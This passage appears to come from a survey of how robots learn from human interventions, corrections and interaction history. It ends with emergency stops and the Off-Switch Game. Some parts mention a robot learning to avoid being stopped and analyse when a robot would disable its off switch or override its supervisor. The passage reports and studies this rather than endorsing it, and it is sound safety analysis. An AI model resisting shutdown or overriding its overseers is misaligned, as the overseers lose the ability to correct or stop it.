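The constraints for good and bad states depend only on when a person takes over, so a stop button can supply them. Spencer and colleagues proved that a learner using only this timing can find a policy that avoids takeovers nearly as well as the best policy it can represent. Copying only the rescues has no such guarantee, since a policy could imitate every rescue perfectly and still keep leaving the road.

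A test of EIL used a one-tenth-scale car that steered by choosing among 64 short manoeuvres. One expert supervised it through a sharp right turn, and the software labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover (about 3 metres of driving) as bad.

| | Expert's steps before collisions stopped | All steps before collisions stopped | Final jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
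| Behaviour cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Expert driving | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

Behaviour cloning was still hitting things after 24 rounds of training. EIL needed about a minute of expert driving and HG-DAgger needed less, so the extra information EIL gets from the timing of interventions did not speed up learning on the real car, although it did in simulation. It did make the car drive more smoothly, whereas the HG-DAgger policy weaved from side to side, probably because its examples were largely sharp recoveries.

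In simulation, the researchers also varied how readily the expert intervened. If the expert stepped in at the slightest error, the car never made the mistakes it could have learned from. The car also learned nothing from an expert who hardly ever intervened.

### When the supervisor is slow, distracted or trusting

The driver in the real-car experiment was alert and had practised intervening at the same level of danger each time. If a supervisor is instead looking at a phone when the car begins to drift, and takes over 40 steps later, EIL marks the first 25 steps of the drift as good enough and only the last 15 as bad. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, simulated an inconsistent expert in a racing game, using a neural network that scored similar-looking states very differently. EIL's performance stopped improving early, and so did HG-DAgger's.

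Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied late takeovers in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. If a supervisor waits until a robot is about to hit a tree, the policy learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. The researchers expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because people start to trust it to recover from small errors. Their supervisors intervened late even without being told to. Some didn't react in time, and others waited to see whether the robot would fix a slowly developing mistake.

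Their method assumes that a person takes over when the total error in a recent stretch of driving exceeds a tolerance, which is higher for a distracted person. Suppose a supervisor with a tolerance of 5 takes over during one stretch, and a supervisor with a tolerance of 3 leaves the robot alone during another. The first stretch contained more than 5 units of error and the second at most 3, so the first was worse. If the tolerances were swapped, the first would contain more than 3 units and the second at most 5, so either could be worse. The robot learns a cost only from pairs where the tolerances establish which stretch was worse. In simulated driving, this reduced crashes compared with methods that ignored delays. The method depends on supervisors reporting afterwards roughly how late they were.

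Attentive people also leave bad actions alone. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. People took over when the robot had stalled or gone backwards for a while, but the quality of its current action was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in. A poor action in a run that is otherwise going well therefore draws no intervention, and EIL would record it as good enough.

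People also have different reasons for waiting. In the user study *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices reacted to clear signs such as a robot that had stopped moving, while experienced operators gave the robot more time and stepped in when it was inefficient. *MILE* (2025) addresses this by modelling why a person chooses not to intervene, instead of applying a fixed rule to every silence. The inference from silence is probably safest in tasks like driving around a corner, where errors are obvious, urgent and serious. It is much weaker when the error is minor, such as carrying a cup slightly too high.

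### Judging actions by their results

Reinforcement learning offers another source of labels, a reward that reflects how the task turned out. The robot tries actions and learns which ones tend to lead to high rewards. The person's interventions help it find good actions, and it need not treat a lack of intervention as approval. HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains real robots this way, and people intervene often early in training and less as the policy improves. *RLIF* (2023) uses the decision to intervene itself as a learning signal.

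Interventions can distort the rewards a robot learns from. If a robot grips a cup badly and a person rescues the delivery, a simple learning algorithm credits the bad grip for the success. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, describes a system that prevents this by not crediting the robot's actions before a takeover for success after it. The review also warns that a robot rewarded for finishing a task may learn to avoid being stopped.

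Teegavarapu and colleagues give a bonus to the actions people take during interventions, so that the policy explores similar ones. With a single estimate of future reward, the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the mistakes that caused the takeover, and the robot would learn to repeat them. They therefore keep two estimates and confine the bonus to the intervention itself. The bonus matters less as interventions become rarer, which suits their finding that people's corrections were often worse than the trained policy's eventual actions. In simulation and on real robots, the method raised success rates by 10 to 50 per cent over competing methods. Corrections can be even poorer on humanoid robots, which are hard to control remotely, and *ROVE* (2026) warns that a policy trained to copy them can learn people's hesitation and errors.

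Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, train a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. This gives each short stretch of action an advantage:

advantage = predicted steps left before − steps taken − predicted steps left after.

If the prediction drops from 100 to 80 over ten steps, the advantage is 10. If it drops only to 95, the advantage is −5. During training, the policy receives each action with a note marking its advantage as positive or negative. In use, it always receives the positive note. This calculation determines the note for the robot's own actions, even if a supervisor was watching and didn't intervene. A person's actions during a correction always count as positive. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification,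 since operators don't always act well.

On espresso-making and varied laundry, the final policy completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as a version tuned on demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In T-shirt folding, however, two rounds of practice without any corrections raised the number of shirts folded per hour by 50 per cent. Physical Intelligence says that corrections work well for obvious mistakes, while speed and consistency have to come from practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains a shared policy on the experience of up to 96 robots without additional expert corrections. The evidence therefore supports retraining more strongly than it supports using human corrections as the main source of data.

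*BEE*, by contrast, gets more out of each correction by looking at how consistent people are. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) keep a VLA model frozen and train a small network to adjust the actions it proposes. Another network predicts how a person would correct each proposal, and how much such corrections vary in each dimension of the action, such as each joint of the arm. The adjusted action must then satisfy

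(1/*D*) Σ (adjusted action − predicted correction)² / σ² ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the *D* dimensions and σ² is the predicted variance in each one. When people plugged in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. The same departure from the predicted correction therefore counts about nine times as much in the consistent joint. Where people agree, the robot stays close to what they did, and elsewhere reinforcement learning has more room to find something better.

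Zhao and colleagues compared *BEE* with the VLA model alone and with two other reinforcement learning methods, RLT and DSRL. RLT learns from corrections but treats all dimensions alike, and DSRL has no mechanism for human corrections. Each method was allowed the same amount of robot data.

| Success rate | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
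| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

People also intervened less while *BEE* was training, for 30.5 per cent of control steps on average compared with 49.0 per cent with RLT. The comparison favours methods that learn quickly. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 96.7 per cent on the charger. Even with *BEE*, people controlled 65 per cent of the steps during training on the cloth task.

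### What a label leaves out

An intervention used only as a training label does not help the current task. In DAgger, the expert's label does not move the robot. After a takeover, the person's steering may save the delivery, but the policy stays the same, so the robot can repeat its mistake two minutes later. Each round of RECAP collects a batch of data and then retrains the policy. Retraining takes about 200 GPU-hours on average, or a little over a day on eight GPUs.

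The label also leaves out the reason for the correction. A saved push records that the arm should have been lower at that point in that kitchen, but not whether the person was worried about a lamp, a full cup or a child standing nearby. The policy therefore needs many examples to learn when the correction applies.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, ask the person to add the reason in words. Someone takes over from the robot, fixes the problem and says, for example, that the mug should stay upright when the robot puts it on the plate. A vision-language model turns this into a short program:

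cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost).

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant, in this case while the robot is putting the mug down, and 0 otherwise. The correction cost rises as the mug tilts, and the task cost keeps the robot from avoiding the problem by doing nothing useful. The system then checks that the program's score on the recording is higher just before the takeover than during the person's correction. If it isn't, the model revises the program. In later attempts, the VLA model, which stays unchanged, proposes several movements. When the program detects the same problem, the robot carries out the movement with the lowest predicted cost.

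With three to six corrections per task, a real robot completed 61.0 per cent of its task stages, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, the success rate reached 84 per cent after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger-style retraining on at least as many corrections reached 28 per cent. Retraining helped when the robot faced the same starting position again, but not when the objects or the room changed. This is good evidence that the reason for a correction carries over to new scenes better than the recorded movement. However, the programs describe only positions and shapes, so they cannot represent a complaint about grip force.

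Pooling labels from many people is also difficult because their preferences can conflict. Suppose half the users of an assistive arm push the cup down to 90 centimetres and the other half raise it to 120. A policy trained to minimise squared error would carry every cup at 105, a height no user chose. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw a related conflict within single tasks, where a person might correct the robot towards a grasp from the left after it had begun to learn one from the right.

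*BEE*'s measure of consistency does not solve this. If those users' corrections trained a single model that could not tell the users apart, it would treat their disagreement as noise. The constraint on height would loosen, and the reward for a completed delivery would determine the height instead. Zhao and colleagues leave multiple operators to future work. Their experiments, like those with RECAP, used tasks where people largely agree on what success is. Pooling corrections does little harm when the goal is to plug a charger into a socket, because people can easily agree on whether it is in. Nobody has shown that pooling works as well for matters of taste.

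### Using the same intervention twice

Many working systems use an intervention immediately and save it for training. Ultra, another partner of Physical Intelligence, runs robots that pack orders in warehouses. When a robot gets stuck, a remote operator takes over so that the customer gets the right order, and the recording helps train the next version of the policy. In one full shift, the robot worked at 96.4 per cent autonomy. The earlier *BlenDAgger* system mixes the person's command into the current movement and also collects it for training.

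*BEE* shortens the wait between acting on a person's correction and learning from it. The robot carries out the correction at once, and the small networks train while the session continues, so later attempts in the same session can benefit. *OopsieRecover* needs no retraining, and the program it writes after one takeover is available for the next attempt.

When an assistive arm uses corrections both to adjust the current task and as training data, it is hard to decide how widely each one should apply. A push around a wet patch on the table matters only for this delivery, while a better way to hold the handle would help everyone. The robot often cannot distinguish the two from the movement alone, which is a practical reason to ask the person why they stepped in.

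## Policies that take the interaction history as input

A person pushes a robot's arm down so that it carries the tea at chest height, then lets go. Suppose the robot's policy, π(action | observation, instruction), receives only the current camera image and the instruction "bring me the tea". Once the hand is gone, nothing in this input shows that the push happened. If the policy learned to carry cups at 120 centimetres, it raises the arm back to that height.

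A policy that also receives a record of the task so far has the form

π(action | observation, instruction, history).

A person's push on the robot stays in the policy's input for the rest of the delivery, so the same fixed weights can produce a low path for that person and a high one for the next. The correction takes effect at once, without waiting for retraining on interventions. It is also easy to undo by deleting the record of the push.

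The main argument for such policies is their generality. A network that receives the raw history needs no list of possible goals or features. If its training data contains enough cases in which a robot changed course after a correction, the network can learn which parts of the history matter. It might even learn from a lack of input, as when one person in Javdani and colleagues' grasping study left one axis entirely to the robot.

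### Four ways to carry the history

| Form | What the robot keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A probability for each value of the hidden quantities | Anything the designer left out of the model |
| Recurrent memory | A limited set of numbers that a network updates as it goes | Details that training gave it no reason to keep |
| Window | The last few observations, actions and inputs | Everything older |
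| Written log | Dated entries that a language model reads | Whatever the entries omit |

A belief is the easiest of these representations to check, since a designer can look up the probability the robot assigns to the person wanting the tea. A recurrent memory needs no hand-built model, but its numbers are unlabeled, so it is hard to tell whether it still stores an earlier correction.

A robot can use several forms of interaction history at once. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a household robot system whose action model, A²-WLA, takes as input six frames from each camera, the oldest about 8.5 seconds old. Because this input excludes a correction made ten seconds ago, the system also keeps a longer log of the controls it actually sent, with the observations before and after them. A language model consults this log when something goes wrong.

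The six-frame window seems to help. On 12 simulated household tasks, an early version of the model succeeded in 13.3 per cent of attempts with all six frames and 8.3 per cent with only the current one. Both tests used the same weights, trained on six frames, so part of the drop may come from giving the network an input unlike its training data.

### When a belief loses nothing

A belief can replace the full history if it gives the same predictions about the future as the history would, for any actions the robot might take. This requires three things:

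- The hidden state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next or what the person wants.
- The robot's probabilities for how the state changes, and for what it will observe in each state, are correct.
- The robot calculates the update exactly and keeps the whole distribution, not just the most likely value.

The belief then contains all the information about the state that the history provides, so the best action is the same after any two histories that lead to the same belief.

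This can fail when people change their minds. In the joystick example, each tilt is four times as likely from someone who wants the drink on that side. Suppose one person tilts left ten times and then right ten times, while another alternates for twenty tilts, ending on the right. If the robot assumes that goals never change, it ignores the order of the tilts and gives both people a 50 per cent chance of wanting the tea, which is on the left. If it allows a 5 per cent chance of a change before each tilt, that probability ends at about 2 per cent for the first person, who has probably switched to the water, and 34 per cent for the second.

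Robots that learn preferences from pushes often break the third condition too, because they keep a single best estimate of the person's weights. A belief over two drinks cannot represent the instruction "keep away from the laptop".

### Scope and expiry

Besides keeping a correction in the history, the policy must determine when it applies. "A bit left" and "keep away from the laptop" are both short spoken corrections, but the second should apply for much longer.

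| | "Keep away from the laptop" | "A bit left" |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Correction that reveals a preference | Correction to one movement |
| Time | 6.0 s | 12.4 s |
| What the robot was doing | Carrying the cup past the laptop | Lowering the cup to the table |
| Scope | Every movement near the laptop, wherever it stands | This placement, about 2 cm to the person's left |
| Expiry | End of the task, or when the person withdraws it | Once the cup has moved 2 cm |

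A simple procedure for using such entries has four steps:

1. When the person gives an input, add an entry with its type, the time, what the robot was doing, its scope and its expiry. If the words leave the scope open, ask.
2. In every cycle, remove the entries whose expiry condition has come true.
3. Select the entries whose scope covers the current step, and choose the action from π(action | observation, instruction, selected entries).
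4. Record what the robot actually did, and use it to check whether the action has satisfied any entry.

If a robot plans twice a second and treats "a bit left" as a new request for 2 centimetres each time it reads the log, it will move the cup 20 centimetres in five seconds. The opposite mistake is to let the instruction to avoid the laptop expire after two seconds, because the arm may then swing over the keyboard on its way back. That instruction also has to refer to the laptop itself rather than a place on the table, or the robot will protect an empty spot when someone moves the laptop.

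Some spoken corrections don't specify how much of the task they apply to. If a person says "slower" to a robot delivering tea, they might be referring to the moment when the tea nearly spilled or to the whole delivery. What the robot was doing when the person spoke is often the best clue.

### Correcting a robot in words

An early system for spoken corrections left expiry to the person. In LILAC, which Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) describe in *No, to the Right*, the person moves the arm with a two-axis joystick throughout, and language determines what the two axes do. The network uses the sentence and the scene to compute a matrix *B*, and the motion is

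action = *B*(scene, sentence) × joystick input.

The action has six components, three for moving the hand and three for turning it. After the person says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pressing down on the stick brings the hand to the book. The book arrives at the shelf slightly tilted, with only a few millimetres of clearance. The person then says "tilt down a little bit", and pressing left now rotates the hand. When the stick is at rest, the action is zero and the arm stays still, so a misunderstood sentence cannot move the robot by itself.

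Each new correction goes on top of a stack, and the person presses a button to remove it once the robot has carried it out. The network receives only the correction on top. If someone said "keep away from the laptop" and then "a bit left", the first correction would have no influence until they removed the second. Cui and colleagues trained the system on directions ("to the right") and references to objects ("towards the blue marker"), not on lasting restrictions like the one about the laptop.

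The language model GPT-3 classified each sentence by whether its meaning depends on the scene. "Tilt down" means the same thing in every scene, so the network ignores the positions of objects when processing it, and one demonstration can serve in many situations. At run time, the software replaces each sentence with the most similar one from the training data. This protects against small changes in wording, but a new kind of request is interpreted as the nearest familiar one.

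Twelve people used LILAC for five desk tasks, including shelving the book and opening a drawer by a small knob. With LILAC, they completed more tasks than they did with the same kind of joystick control under one fixed instruction, and more than an autonomous policy did. They also found LILAC more reliable, more precise and easier to use. All three methods learned from the same 50 full demonstrations, and LILAC had under two hours of extra correction data. Autonomous policies usually need far more demonstrations than that, so the study shows LILAC's advantage over autonomy only for a small dataset.

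*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) applied spoken corrections to an autonomous robot policy. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) group it with methods in which a policy has learned to follow spoken coaching, such as "move arm left", and developers then fine-tune the policy on the corrections. In such a system, a sentence can redirect the robot to another object or change its plan, but developers need new data and a new version of the policy whenever conditions change.

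### What one sentence can fix in a frozen policy

Kwon and colleagues studied how much a sentence can change a robot's behavior when its policy is not retrained. They ran two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside the models' fine-tuning data. One person then sorted every instruction that had led to a failure into one of four groups.

| What went wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
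|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task, such as which bowl is "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Reached the right target but moved too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Did the first part of the task and abandoned the second | 5% | 7% |

Their method addresses only the third row. Someone watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns it into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds a short push to the policy's own actions:

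corrected action = policy's action + bias.

The bias rises from zero and returns to zero within the window, often in half a second or less. "More" means between 0.5 and 0.8 of the controller's largest step. The policy never receives the sentence, and after the window it finishes the task alone. The software replays the same bias in every attempt at the task, so the correction is very brief within each attempt but applies to all of them.

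On a real arm with a relocated base, π0.5 picked up and placed an object in 10 of 30 trials in each of two conditions. When given one sentence for each set of ten failing trials, it succeeded in all 30. With an unfamiliar object, successes rose from 2 to 24 of 30. There were still no successes at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, as expected from the table, because those tasks failed for lack of a plan.

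In simulation, the method recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The study did not compare it with simply trying again, so some recoveries may be luck. The method worked best when a task failed in the same way every time. When GPT-5 mini wrote corrections from the same videos, none worked in up to ten attempts. The person seems to contribute a sense of how large the miss was and when it happened. However, that person was always one of the researchers, who spent 40 to 80 seconds on each sentence for the real robot, and a user in the middle of a task may be less exact.

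### When a correction makes things worse

A stored correction can also spoil attempts that would have gone well. Kwon and colleagues write the net effect as

gain = failure rate × share of failures fixed − success rate × share of successes broken.

In one simulated test, a robot had to put a mug in a microwave, and the same one-sentence correction was replayed in all 50 attempts. It fixed 5 of the 9 attempts that failed without it but broke 8 of the 41 that succeeded, a net loss of three successes. At those rates, replaying the correction helps only if the policy fails more than 26 per cent of the time without it. The correction was right for the attempt that prompted it, but it was applied too broadly.

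If the sentence is passed to the policy as text, a frozen VLA model may ignore it or respond unexpectedly. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, point out that two instructions with the same meaning can produce very different behaviour. They trained a second model to find wordings that work. It takes the current image as input and generates a new instruction each time the robot plans. When a person took a green cube back out of its basket, the second model generated an instruction to put it in again, and the robot did so. Without the second model, the robot put the cube in the wrong basket.

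The new wording sometimes lowers the success rate, so Jeong and colleagues also predict, before the robot starts, whether changing the instruction will help. They set the threshold for intervening using held-out situations where the new wording had done harm, so that only about 10 per cent of such situations would pass it. This calibration cut the rate of intervening in harmful cases from 38.9 to 9.3 per cent in simulation and from 61.1 to 2.2 per cent on a real robot. It had a smaller effect on overall success in simulation, which was 70.9 per cent when the second model always intervened, 75.0 with the uncalibrated prediction and 76.0 with the calibrated one. The 10 per cent limit is guaranteed only while new situations resemble the held-out ones.

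No person gave the instructions in these experiments, but a robot that added a user's corrections to its prompt would depend on the same unpredictable link between words and movement.

### Tasks that people repeat

*SARI*, by Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, uses the repetition in everyday tasks, such as opening the fridge, to help people who live with an assistive arm. During a task, one network estimates what the task is from the sequence of robot positions and joystick commands so far. A second network outputs the movement the person made before in similar situations. A third estimates whether the current input resembles earlier ones, and this estimate sets the robot's share of the motion. When the person starts a new task, the robot's share drops and the person steers alone.

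Within a task, SARI uses the interaction history as context. This history excludes the robot's own assistance, which avoids the feedback loop that can arise when a robot infers goals from the arm's path. Between tasks, SARI retrains all three networks on everything it has recorded.

Jonnavittula and colleagues also calculated how far a mistaken robot could pull someone off target. Suppose the robot is convinced that the person wants an old goal while they steer for a new one. If each side's command is proportional to its remaining distance, the arm settles where the two commands cancel:

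final error = robot's maximum share × distance between the two goals.

The hardest case is a new goal close to an old one. If the robot's share of control is capped at 0.8 and the new cup is 10 centimetres from the old one, the arm stops 8 centimetres short of the new cup. A cup on the other side of the room causes less trouble, because the person's commands look unfamiliar and the robot gives up control.

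With simulated users, SARI's accuracy stayed about the same as the robot learned up to 20 goals, but fell as it learned up to eight kitchen skills, such as stabbing fruit and pushing a bowl, partly because different skills pass through similar positions. In studies with real users, SARI matched a method that was given the goals in advance, and did better than the alternatives on new tasks. Two of the three studies were with non-disabled people, and the third was a pilot with one disabled adult who regularly uses an assistive arm.

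### Learning from rewards without retraining

SARI still changes its weights between tasks. In-context reinforcement learning avoids this by training a network to improve from the history alone. The usual recipe, called algorithm distillation, starts with records of a robot getting better at a task over many attempts. A network learns to predict each action from everything that came before it in the record, by minimising

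−Σ log π(action | observation, instruction, history so far).

The network has to learn how behaviour changes with experience to predict later, better actions. It can then improve from one attempt to the next on a new task without updating its weights.

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, added a network to existing VLA models with a recurrent memory of past observations, actions, rewards and the ends of attempts. Across 12 simulated two-armed tasks, it raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 50.9 to 63.4 per cent. On the six tasks that were not in its training data, the rate rose from 53.3 to 60.6 per cent, about the same as with a reinforcement learning method that does update the weights.

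On a real arm, the robot put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate, with 45 runs of four attempts each.

| | π0.5 alone | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 46.7% | 42.2% | 48.9% | 60.0% | 62.2% |

People corrected the robot while Shi and colleagues collected the training data for this task. An operator steered for the first third of each attempt in one stage, for two-thirds in the next, and for the whole attempt in the last. The researchers joined attempts from these stages into sequences, always ordered from worst to best. A network could do well on such data just by acting more expertly in later attempts, whatever had gone wrong in earlier ones. In simulation, success stopped rising when the researchers kept feeding in the history of the first attempt. This result is consistent with the network learning from new experience, but a network that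 only counted attempts would have stopped improving too.

Another experiment better tests whether the policy uses past rewards or only counts attempts. The robot had to put a power adapter "into the plate", with a green and a yellow plate on the table, and only the reward after each attempt showed which one was right. The robot could not identify the right colour by counting attempts, but over 44 runs its success rate rose after the first reward. The training data included pairs of histories with the same first attempt but opposite rewards and opposite next choices, so the network had to use the reward.

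A person would have resolved this by saying "the green one". The reward in this task works much like a person's approval, except that it always arrives and is never wrong.

### Corrections from another model

A²-WLA does act on corrections in words, but they come from a vision-language model called MetaBrain. When the robot misses a grasp, the system pauses, and MetaBrain reviews the log and writes an instruction such as "realign the filter". The correction branch combines four things into a code *c*: this instruction, the positions of the relevant objects, the actions already tried, and the movement the policy would make next without help. The code then adjusts the internal values *h* of the network that generates the movement:

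new *h* = *h* + α × adjustment(*h*, *c*).

The original policy stays frozen, and the branch is also frozen during use. Because the code includes what the robot has already tried, the same words can lead to a different movement on the second attempt.

The researchers removed parts of this input on 12 simulated household tasks, with 120 attempts for each version.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No correction branch | 41.7% |
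| Without instruction, task text and object positions | 43.3% |
| With only the latest step of history | 44.2% |
| Without the movement planned next | 47.5% |
| Without object positions | 49.2% |
| Full correction branch | 52.5% |

Cutting the history to one step removed most of the benefit, which is good evidence that the branch uses the history. On new instances of the same tasks, success was 50.8 per cent without the branch, 52.5 per cent without the corrective words and 58.3 per cent with the full system. A simpler method that turned the same advice into a geometric shift of the hand achieved nearly the same average task score, so the learned code was not clearly the best way to apply a correction.

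After a failed grasp, a real robot making pour-over coffee placed the filter on the cup in 94 of 100 trials with a correction module, compared with 14 of 100 when the policy simply tried again. For removing the filter, the figures were 82 and 8. This smaller module receives current observations and up to 64 past changes of state but no corrective text, so the trials support using history but provide no evidence about using instructions.

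### Whose input the history holds

| Work | What the system acts on during use | Source of the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues (LILAC) | The newest sentence, the scene and the joystick | 12 users |
| Kwon and colleagues | A stored bias | The researchers, after a failure |
| Jeong and colleagues | The current image and a generated instruction | Another model |
| Jonnavittula and colleagues (SARI) | Robot positions and joystick commands | Simulated and real users |
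| Shi and colleagues (VLRLA) | Observations, actions and rewards | None during use |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (A²-WLA) | Past actions, outcomes and instructions | Another model |

None of these six studies tests the case from the start of this section, where a person corrects a robot once, in passing, and a fixed policy follows that correction until the task ends. LILAC comes closest in its handling of language, but it acts on only one sentence at a time. No one corrected the systems with the longest memories while they ran, and the A²-WLA evaluation counted a human takeover as a failure.

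Human corrections are likely to be harder to use than the inputs in those systems. MetaBrain's instructions specify whose left is meant, and the system checks the positions of objects before acting. A person who is busy with their hands may just say "left", perhaps two seconds late, and later contradict that correction without noticing. People may also forget that an old correction still applies and not understand why the robot is taking a detour.

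### Copying, rare histories and delay

A policy that takes its own past actions as input can learn to repeat them instead of using what the robot's sensors show of the scene. Robot movements are smooth, so the last action is usually an excellent predictor of the next one. If a demonstration continues as before in 95 steps out of 100, a policy that always repeats the last action is right 95 per cent of the time, but wrong in the five steps when the hand should turn or close. Researchers call this the copycat problem. It could also keep a policy from responding to a human's corrective push, because far more steps come before the push than after it.

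SARI avoids part of the copying problem by leaving the robot's assistance out of the record. VLRLA also discourages copying by pairing histories that are identical except for their rewards but require different actions, so a policy that copies cannot get both right. Training on pairs of histories that differ only in what the person said should do the same for human corrections.

Long histories also create situations that the training data barely covers. A²-WLA analysed 20,000 demonstrations of household tasks. Putting a drill in a toolbox occurred in 30 of them, but with 16 different pairs of preceding steps, none of which appeared more than five times. Across 97 tasks, 62.8 per cent of the combinations of a step and the two before it appeared in at most five demonstrations. These rare combinations made up only 3.7 per cent of all occurrences in the demonstrations, but a user who keeps interrupting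 would probably increase that share.

Networks can also come to depend on the interaction history. When Shi and colleagues blanked the memory in simulation, the success rate on two tasks fell to nearly zero, even though ordinary π0.5, which has no such memory, succeeds at both more than 90 per cent of the time.

Memory and speed set further limits. A standard transformer compares every item in the history with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. VLRLA compresses older material for this reason. A written log stays compact but needs a language model to interpret it. A²-WLA's system allows MetaBrain ten seconds per request and 60 seconds for a whole recovery. When a memory limit forced the researchers to replace the 27-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter one, the smaller model was worse at judging when to step in and sometimes interrupted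 the robot needlessly.

As with QuickLAP's spoken corrections, such a delay matters less for a lasting instruction like "keep away from the laptop" than for an immediate one like "a bit left". A robot that accepts both needs a fast route from the person's input to the motors and a slower one that works out what to remember.

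## Overrides and approvals when person and robot disagree

A person presses the stop button while a kitchen robot arm is bringing them tea. The robot estimates a 98 per cent probability that they want it, and the camera image shows no sign of a problem. The arm stops if the software treats the press as an order, but if the software treats it as one more piece of evidence, the estimate might fall to 90 per cent and the arm would keep moving.

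The argument for always obeying an override is that people use one when they think the robot is wrong. If the robot checked its own estimate before complying, it would be relying on the estimate in dispute. The argument against is that people panic, misremember and press the wrong button, and a robot that always obeys carries out those mistakes.

### Why emergency stops bypass the policy

A robot that infers a person's intent can be confident but wrong, for instance when the person's goal isn't on the robot's list of possible goals. A stop command that had to pass through the same software would be least likely to work during such errors, when the person would need it most.

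Safety rules for machinery therefore keep the emergency stop separate from the policy. ISO's standard *Safety of machinery* (2015) calls for an emergency stop that a person can trigger with a single action and that overrides the machine's other functions at all times. On an industrial arm made by ABB, the emergency stop cuts power to the motors, so it works regardless of what the policy outputs.

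The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives the stop control priority over the start controls and requires the emergency stop to work in every operating mode. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow a restart, so a person can stop the machine with one action but needs another to restart it. For machines that learn, the regulation prohibits both the machine and its operators from changing its settings during learning if the change could create a hazard, which would rule out a robot that learned to avoid its own stop button.

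Cutting the power isn't always safe, since an unpowered arm might drop a cup of hot tea into someone's lap. The regulation requires the emergency stop to end the dangerous process quickly "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger protective movements where necessary. The robot must still obey the order to stop, but the manufacturer decides in advance how that machine stops safely.

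### The off-switch game

Engineers can wire a stop button so that the software cannot override it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what a robot would do if it could disable its own off switch.

In their model, the robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take a planned action at once, bypassing the person; announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

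Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless person | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs at rate *p* | 10(1 − *p*) | −10*p* | 6 − 10*p* |

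A faultless person blocks the action only when it is bad, so waiting beats acting by 4. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate *p*, waiting is better as long as 6 − 10*p* is more than 2, which means *p* has to be below 0.4. Asking also takes time and attention. If that costs *c*, the condition becomes

*p* < (4 − *c*) / 10.

If asking the person carries a penalty of 1, the robot does better alone only when the person errs in more than 30 per cent of cases. With a penalty of 4, asking isn't worthwhile even if the person never errs.

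The result depends on the robot's confidence. If it gives the action a probability *q* of being good, and *q* is at least one half, acting yields 20*q* − 10 and waiting yields 10*q* − 10*p*. Leaving aside the cost of asking, waiting wins while

*p* < 1 − *q*.

A robot should defer if it expects to be wrong more often than the person is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, a robot never gains by disabling its off switch, however confident it is. But a robot that is certain what the person wants will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

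Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has accurate information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would make the trip more dangerous. If *q* is 0.99 and the toddler presses at random, so that *p* is 0.5, acting yields 9.8 and deferring yields only 4.9.

The same formula gives a bad result if the robot is overconfident. Suppose it estimates *q* at 0.99 when the true value is 0.6, and an adult supervisor errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates 9.8 for acting and 8.9 for waiting, so it acts. At the true *q*, acting yields 2 and waiting would have yielded 5. The toddler's car and this robot do the same calculation, which cannot show which of them has the right *q*. This is the strongest reason not to leave the decision to the robot.

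A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use the noisily rational model, in which a person errs less when more is at stake and allows an action of value *U* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)).

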